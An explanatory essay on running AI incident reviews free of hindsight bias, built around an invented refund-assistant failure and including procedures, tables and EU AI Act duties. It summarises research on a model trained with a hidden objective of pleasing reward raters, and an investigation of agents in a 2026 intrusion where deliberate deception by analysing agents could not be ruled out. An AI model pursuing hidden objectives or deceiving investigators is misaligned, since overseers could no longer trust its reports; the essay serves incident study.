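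No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing an interpretability output makes a failure seem more foreseeable, so this argument relies on the older studies. The output could instead make the failure seem less foreseeable. If it took a specialised tool to find the cause, managers may conclude that nobody could have known, although in this case an ordinary log would have shown it. Researchers could test both possibilities by giving two groups of reviewers the same incident file and confirmed cause, adding the feature list for one group only, and asking each reviewer to estimate the chance that an attentive team would have found the problem in time.

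A team can record when each piece of evidence was created and when someone first saw it. An output made after the incident can support a finding about the cause, but not a finding that someone should have known. Output from a tool that was already running before the incident can support both. For example, if the retailer had been monitoring a feature and had ignored an alarm, the alarm would belong in the record of what people knew.

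### Testing the remedies

Telling people about these biases does little to reduce them. Fischhoff's second experiment asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as if they had not known it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their participants whether outcomes should count, and seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successful decisions more highly.

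More elaborate remedies have a mixed record. Guilbault and colleagues found no less hindsight bias in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Their comparison grouped all the remedies together, so it could have missed one that works.

The most promising remedy for hindsight bias is to consider how else things could have gone. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history and three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis. Others were told that a particular diagnosis was correct and then said what probability they would have given it beforehand. Some people in both groups also had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might be right. Among those who had been told the answer, fewer of the people who gave reasons showed the bias.

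A refund reviewer could list two other things that might have gone wrong after the policy change. The assistant might have refused customers entitled to refunds, or quoted the new rules while still approving refunds under the old ones. According to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, the size of hindsight bias depends on how easily other outcomes come to mind, so she should stop at two or three, as with rival causes.

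A judge who doesn't know the outcome can't be swayed by it, so keeping her blind should work better than any instruction to ignore it. Blinding is harder here than in a fingerprint laboratory, because nobody asks for an outside opinion on a decision that went well. The case manager can disguise the decision by putting it among several others from the same period that caused no trouble. If the judge must know about the incident, the questions can at least be about the process. *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions*, Credentialing Resource Center's advice for hospitals, suggests that whoever screens a case should write specific questions for the reviewer about the care and not the result. It gives no evidence that this works, and a screener who knows the outcome may write questions that point straight to the mistake.

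Reviewers can use dated records to reconstruct what people knew. Baron and Hershey recommend reanalysing a bad decision from the decision maker's position at the time. Interviews are a poor basis for this because people can misremember their earlier judgements. On the eve of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, and later asked them to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. A team member who says "I had a bad feeling about that document" may be sincerely mistaken about what they felt at the time.

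Records don't change, but someone has to select them, and a person who knows the outcome will find the relevant email in minutes. The case manager should therefore collect everything from a fixed period and leave out later comments. None of these studies measured whether working from dated records makes the final verdict fairer.

### One ticket among 212

Three weeks before the team discovered the forbidden refunds, a shop employee filed a ticket: "Customer says the chat promised him 60 days. Is the old policy still in there?" Someone gave the customer a voucher and closed it. It was one of 212 tickets about the assistant that month. (The ticket and all the figures below are invented.)

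Anyone who reads this ticket after the replay will find it damning, so the case manager collects all 212 tickets as they looked at the time. He finds five people in other departments who haven't heard about the incident and tells them, truthfully, that he is reviewing how the company handles tickets. He also tells them how many people were on the team and what else it had to do that month. Each person reads all the tickets and picks the ten they would follow up first.

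One of the five readers picks the ticket about the old policy. Someone picking at random would choose it 10 ÷ 212, or about 5%, of the time, so it may have stood out a little. But because only five people read the tickets, the true share of careful people who would pick it could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Five readers can settle the question only if nearly all of them agree. If all five had picked it, the share would very probably be above 48%, and it would be hard to argue that the ticket was easy to miss.

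The case manager also needs to ask what it would have taken to follow up a missed warning. In *Hindsight bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point about the minor warnings that came to light after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They were among many others, and a government that acted on them would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious.

Suppose that 30 of the 212 tickets named a possible fault about as specifically as this one did. That makes 360 a year, and last year two of them pointed to a fault that cost the retailer the equivalent of 100 hours of work. The expected benefit of following up one such ticket is

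(2 ÷ 360) × 100 hours ≈ 0.56 hours, or about 33 minutes

A full, hour-long investigation of each of them was therefore not worth starting, but it was worth taking ten minutes to look at the list of documents the assistant could open. Doing the same calculation with hindsight means replacing 2 ÷ 360 with 1, which makes almost any amount of checking seem obviously worthwhile.

So the team was reasonable not to investigate the ticket at length, but somebody should have glanced at the document list. Whether that omission counts against anyone depends on whose job it was to check. If staff closed tickets as soon as the customer was satisfied, and nobody had to pass them on, the finding should describe that arrangement and the report should propose a change to it. For example, the ticket system could forward anything that mentions a policy document to the colleague who maintains the documents.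 Nine such tickets a month would take an hour and a half. Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to punish people who make mistakes in an unreliable system without also improving the system.

Reviewers may also be wrong to focus on the ticket. It gets attention because it is vivid, but the decision that mattered more came earlier, when someone added the new policy and left the old one in place. Reviewers can judge that decision without the ticket or the 40 refunds. They need to know whether the colleague had a checklist, whether it included removing old versions, and whether the supplier's instructions explained that the assistant searches every document in the store. If the instructions were clear and she had read them, a reasonable team would have removed the old policy.

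### When an outcome is fair evidence

Reviewers can give outcomes some weight. Baron and Hershey point out that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well, and that this is sensible. An outsider who knows only that something went badly can reasonably start by guessing that the decision was poor.

Suppose the managers had thought there was a 20% chance that the team was careless with its documents. A careless team has an incident like this in 30% of years, and a careful one in 6%. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.06 = 5, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, and the managers should now put the chance at about 56%. That justifies an inquiry but not yet a verdict. Once the inquiry has established what the team knew and did, its findings already cover most of what the incident suggested about the team, so marking the team down again for the 40 refunds would count the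 same evidence twice. If the records are incomplete, the outcome should still carry some weight, and more if people have a motive to hide what they knew.

People can also learn from an outcome what to expect in the next case. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of them won by the Gurkhas. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, she is right to raise her estimate of their chances in the next such war, and simple counting would move it from 50% to 60%. The refund team should likewise now think an old document more likely to cause trouble, and the managers can expect more of the team than before.

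People with hindsight bias tend to miss this lesson because they think they already knew it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence. This overconfidence can make the past look free of surprises and leave people unprepared for new ones. A team that dismisses the old document as one colleague's obvious mistake will probably not check the warranty terms, the delivery rules or anything else the retailer has revised since installing the assistant.

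## Building these checks into an incident review

The refund review has used about a dozen controls, and a team under pressure won't remember them all in the right order. Before the next incident, somebody has to combine them into one procedure and decide who does what and which controls a small team can leave out.

### Stopping the harm first

As soon as the retailer discovers the forbidden refunds, a responder should stop the assistant from approving any more, without waiting for blinding. She can read anything and talk to anyone while she does this, and she doesn't need to know the cause. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) similarly advises software engineers to get the service working, save the logs, and look for the cause afterwards.

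A fix that assumes a cause can mislead the investigation. Suppose the team lead rewrites the assistant's instructions on tone, and a colleague tidies up the document store the same afternoon. The bad refunds stop, and everyone concludes that tone was the problem, though the document store may have been. Sending every refund request to a member of staff would stop the harm without assuming a cause, and the team could easily undo it later. The responder should also save the system prompt, document store, logs and model version (or the version's exact name, if a supplier runs the model) before anyone changes them, because the replay depends on them.

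After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began containment weeks before it published its account of the causes on 26 August. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the alert to 12:03 UTC on 19 July 2026 and the first steps to stop the evaluation runs to 17:37 the same day. As part of containment, it deactivated and encrypted the model most involved, so the outside investigators couldn't run it. A team that has to withdraw a system should try to keep a sealed copy that investigators can use for replays.

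### The full procedure

Before any incident, the organisation names a case manager and a deputy. It gives each investigator the reading test and the test that mixes random outputs with real ones. It also agrees on the wording for each strength of evidence and rehearses a replay to check that it can restore an old version of the assistant. For each tool, this might take the case manager two or three days and each investigator half a day.

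The table covers an incident the size of the refund case. The hours are estimates.

| When | Task | Who | Record | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Stop the harm and save a copy of the system | Responder | Every change, with its time | 2 |
| First day | Write down the theory and what it predicts | Team lead | Prediction record | 1 |
| First day | Sort the information and release it in order | Case manager | Who saw what, and when | 4 |
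| Second day | Read the logs, then the transcripts | First investigator | Signed reading with confidence ratings | 4 |
| Second day | Describe the features before seeing their labels | Second investigator | Signed descriptions | 4 |
| Third day | Compare the rival causes | Both investigators and the colleague who maintains the policies | Evidence table | 3 |
| Third and fourth days | Replay the conversations, changing one thing at a time | Responder, and a rater who doesn't know which version is which | Counts for each version | 8 |
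| Fifth day | Write the finding and list any failed predictions | Case manager | Draft report | 4 |
| Following week | Judge whether anyone should have foreseen it | Five readers from other departments | Choices made without knowing the outcome | 10 |

That comes to 40 hours spread over 12 people, five of whom spend only two hours each. The team lead writes down a prediction before seeing the output because one made afterward is worth much less. The investigators work separately so that the reading of the features counts as independent evidence. Other people judge whether the incident was foreseeable because those who found the cause already know the outcome.

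If the logs suggest two or three causes, a team can often go straight to the replay and read the features only if none of the changes tested there makes much difference.

### A version for three people

The retailer may have only three people who understand the assistant. They can do the following in about 12 hours of work:

1. The team lead stops the harm and saves a copy of the system (1 hour). Without the copy there can be no replay.
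2. She writes down her theory, a probability and one result that would count against it, and sends this to the third colleague only (half an hour). This is the cheapest control, and it may show her that her favourite piece of evidence fits every cause.
3. The second colleague reads the logs and transcripts before hearing the theory (3 hours). Somebody has to read them anyway, so the order costs nothing.
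4. The second and third colleagues each name a rival cause that they find plausible (half an hour). Otherwise the replay will test only the lead's theory.
5. The third colleague replays the conversations unchanged, then with each suspected cause removed, and shuffles the replies. The second judges them without knowing which version produced each one (6 hours).
6. They word the finding according to the strength of the evidence (1 hour).

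This version doesn't use interpretability outputs as evidence, because three people can't spare a day to check feature labels and an unchecked reading is very weak evidence. In the CHIVE experiments, Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools added nothing for AI readers who already had the transcript. The team can still use the tool to look for ideas after step 4, as long as it treats anything it finds as one more possible cause to test in the replay.

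It also leaves out the five outside readers, so the report should not judge whether anyone ought to have foreseen the incident unless someone from another department reviews that question separately.

If all three have already discussed the theory in a group chat, the second colleague's reading won't be blind, and the report should mention this. The discussion affects the replay less, because judging whether a reply approves a refund is easier than judging what a feature means.

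Nobody has tested either version as a whole. The choice of which controls to keep depends on the evidence for each one and the effort it takes.

### Blameless postmortems

Software companies have a standard review called the blameless postmortem. After an outage, the people involved write down what happened, what it affected, what caused it and what they will change. They assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had. John Allspaw, then an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in 2012 that people who expect punishment will hold back details that others need to prevent a repeat. The refund team should make the same assumption, so that the colleague who left the old policy in place is more likely to say so.

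A team can still settle on the wrong cause in a blameless postmortem. Everyone is usually in one room with one timeline, so their readings of the evidence are no longer independent. Blamelessness may even make a weak interpretability finding more attractive, because "the assistant tried to placate upset customers" is a comfortable conclusion when nobody wants to blame a colleague. The simplest remedy is to collect the signed readings and the prediction record before the meeting.

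### Who investigated the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI mainly investigated the July 2026 attack itself, with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI (2026) announced in late July that outside advisers had been checking its understanding of events since early in the response. Its staff reviewed its models' actions and written reasoning across millions of past training and evaluation runs. A safety group inside the company and a committee of its foundation's board oversaw the work.

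METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did a separate investigation at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

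The investigators took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how its own investigation had gone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone after its feedback. They stand by their findings but say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls. One reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted future investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

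Neither report mentions blinding, written predictions or a list of rival causes in its account of how the investigators worked. The investigators may still have used some of these.

The METR report shows why selection matters. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and concluded that the supplied transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. The investigators then received a much fuller set, chosen by a simple rule, and substantially revised their report. A refund team that opens the tool only on the 40 forbidden refunds has a similar problem.

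The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents' biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions, and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the agents.

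The investigators checked some of their work against known answers. For example, they estimated when particular actions took place, then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 of them. The estimates were right to within a few minutes. The investigators had no known answers for the agents' motives.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act calls this tendency automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists some uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine among the high-risk uses, so a shop's refund assistant would probably not count.

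The duty applies to people who supervise a system in use, not those who investigate it after a failure. It also requires only awareness, and in the experiments on hindsight and outcome bias, telling people about a bias did little to reduce it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

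Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's draft guidance, the provider must report immediately, and at the latest within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

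A team can meet these deadlines without rushing its causal finding. For a death, the duty to report begins when the provider suspects that the system caused it, and the European Commission's *Article 73* page confirms that a first report may be incomplete. The team can therefore report its suspicion on time, labeled as such, and send the tested finding later.

The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, Article 73 forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities first. Replaying the incident on a separate copy of the system is the obvious way to comply.

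The application dates have changed. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, but a law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 is one of the postponed duties. It is less clear whether Article 73 is postponed, because it applies only to providers of high-risk systems but belongs to a different chapter of the Act. A provider should get legal advice before assuming that it can wait to comply with Article 73.

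Neither article requires investigators to use blinding, rival hypotheses or any other control on their bias, and no other AI law appears to. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the Commission's draft guidance came with a template for incident reports. A template could be an easy place to ask which other causes the investigators considered and how they tested them.

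### Planting cases with known causes

An organisation can find out whether its procedure works by testing it on cases where it planted the cause. It can't learn this from ordinary reviews, because it rarely finds out the true cause independently of the review.

Some forensic laboratories do something similar with blind proficiency tests, in which examiners receive a made-up case without knowing it is a test. Hundl and colleagues reported in 2020 that the Houston Forensic Science Center had put 973 samples with known answers into its casework between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. Most laboratories announce their tests, which is easier, but people may take more care when they know somebody is checking.

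*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes the nearest equivalent for AI, Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Another group had trained the model to do whatever the automatic raters used in training supposedly liked, such as putting chocolate in recipes, even when users wouldn't want it. The team that missed this objective could only chat with the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

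The result is encouraging, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The fourth team may have failed because of its limited access. The game also included no sound model, so it could not test for false alarms, and nobody gave the teams a wrong theory at the start. *AuditBench*, with 56 models, is a larger test of the same kind, but its investigator was an AI.

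An incident review needs planted cases with ordinary causes, because tools that find a deliberately trained quirk may not help find an outdated document. These cases also take less work to make than a trained quirk. The case manager could give a copy of the assistant an old delivery policy, simulate customer conversations with it, and give the team the 40 worst. In other cases the planted cause should be a changed prompt or a broken tool, and some cases should have no fault, only a customer who misread the rules.

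Half of the cases, chosen at random, should arrive with a wrong theory from a manager. The organisation can then measure how far the suggestion pulls the finding:

pull = P(finding names the suggested cause | manager suggested it) − P(finding names that cause | no suggestion)

Suppose the team blames the suggested cause in 4 of 10 cases when there is a suggestion, and blames the same cause in 1 of 10 when there is no suggestion. The estimated effect of the suggestion is 30 percentage points, but with so few cases, a rough 95% interval runs from −6 to 66 points.

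Staff should know that a few cases each year will be planted, but not which ones. The responder, however, has to know which cases are planted so that no one shuts down a real service because of one.

### What to measure

The organisation should track these figures for planted cases:

- how often the team names the right cause;
- how often it reports a fault when there isn't one;
- the pull of a wrong suggestion;
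- how good its probabilities are;
- how many hours and days each case takes;
- how often somebody recognises the case as a test.

The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of probability estimates. It is the average of (probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the named cause was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. A team that is 90% sure of the cause in each of ten cases and right in five of them scores (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.41. It would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

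For real incidents, the useful figures are how often the same failure comes back after the fix and how often later evidence overturns a finding. Both take months to collect.

No single retailer will collect enough cases to compare two procedures. A study would need about 80 cases with each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of correct findings from 60% to 80%. A university or an industry body could run that many cases by giving the same planted cases to many teams. A company with four cases a year can still use them to find particular mistakes, such as always opening the feature list first.

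### Objections

The finding takes about a week, but the harm stops on the first day if the team can contain the failure without knowing its cause. Delay is a much stronger objection when the team can't, for example in a hospital that can't do without the system. The team should then test its leading suspicion at once with a replay, including an unchanged version for comparison, and fix whatever the replay points to. It can call the finding provisional and do the slower steps afterwards.

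The team lead knows the assistant best, and the blinded procedure still uses her knowledge through her prediction record, her prior odds and her suggestions for the replay. She can also explain how the system works at any time. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's researchers in this way, for instance to learn how the company had put the transcripts together. But she should not share her opinion of what went wrong in these 40 conversations. The difference between explanation and opinion isn't always clear, and a case manager who knows less than she does may hold back a fact that matters. The first investigator should therefore be able to ask for more information at any point, and the case manager should record the request.

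The probabilities in an evidence table are guesses, and so is any result calculated from them. The team can find out which guesses the conclusion depends on by halving or doubling each one. If the leading cause changes, the team should say that the question is open. If the team can count how many refunds the assistant approved in each version of the replay, the final report should give those counts instead of "75% likely".

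Incident reviewers may fill in a checklist without thinking through the checks. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a surgical safety checklist. Ontario later asked its hospitals to use such checklists, and in 2014 Urbach and colleagues found that deaths across 101 hospitals had gone from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, but staff may also have ticked the boxes without making the checks. Intelligence analysts trained in a method for comparing competing hypotheses skipped some of its steps.

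Regulators have a similar choice about human oversight. They can ask for a checklist, or for the kind of empirical evaluation that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* considers, which would measure whether oversight works. The checklist is much cheaper, but a company can complete it without its overseers getting better at their job.

An incident team can limit the paperwork by keeping only records that somebody uses later. The case manager compares the prediction record with the draft finding, and later readers use the list of who saw what to judge how far to trust each reading. If a form has changed nothing in five reviews, and investigators do just as well on planted cases without it, the team should drop it.
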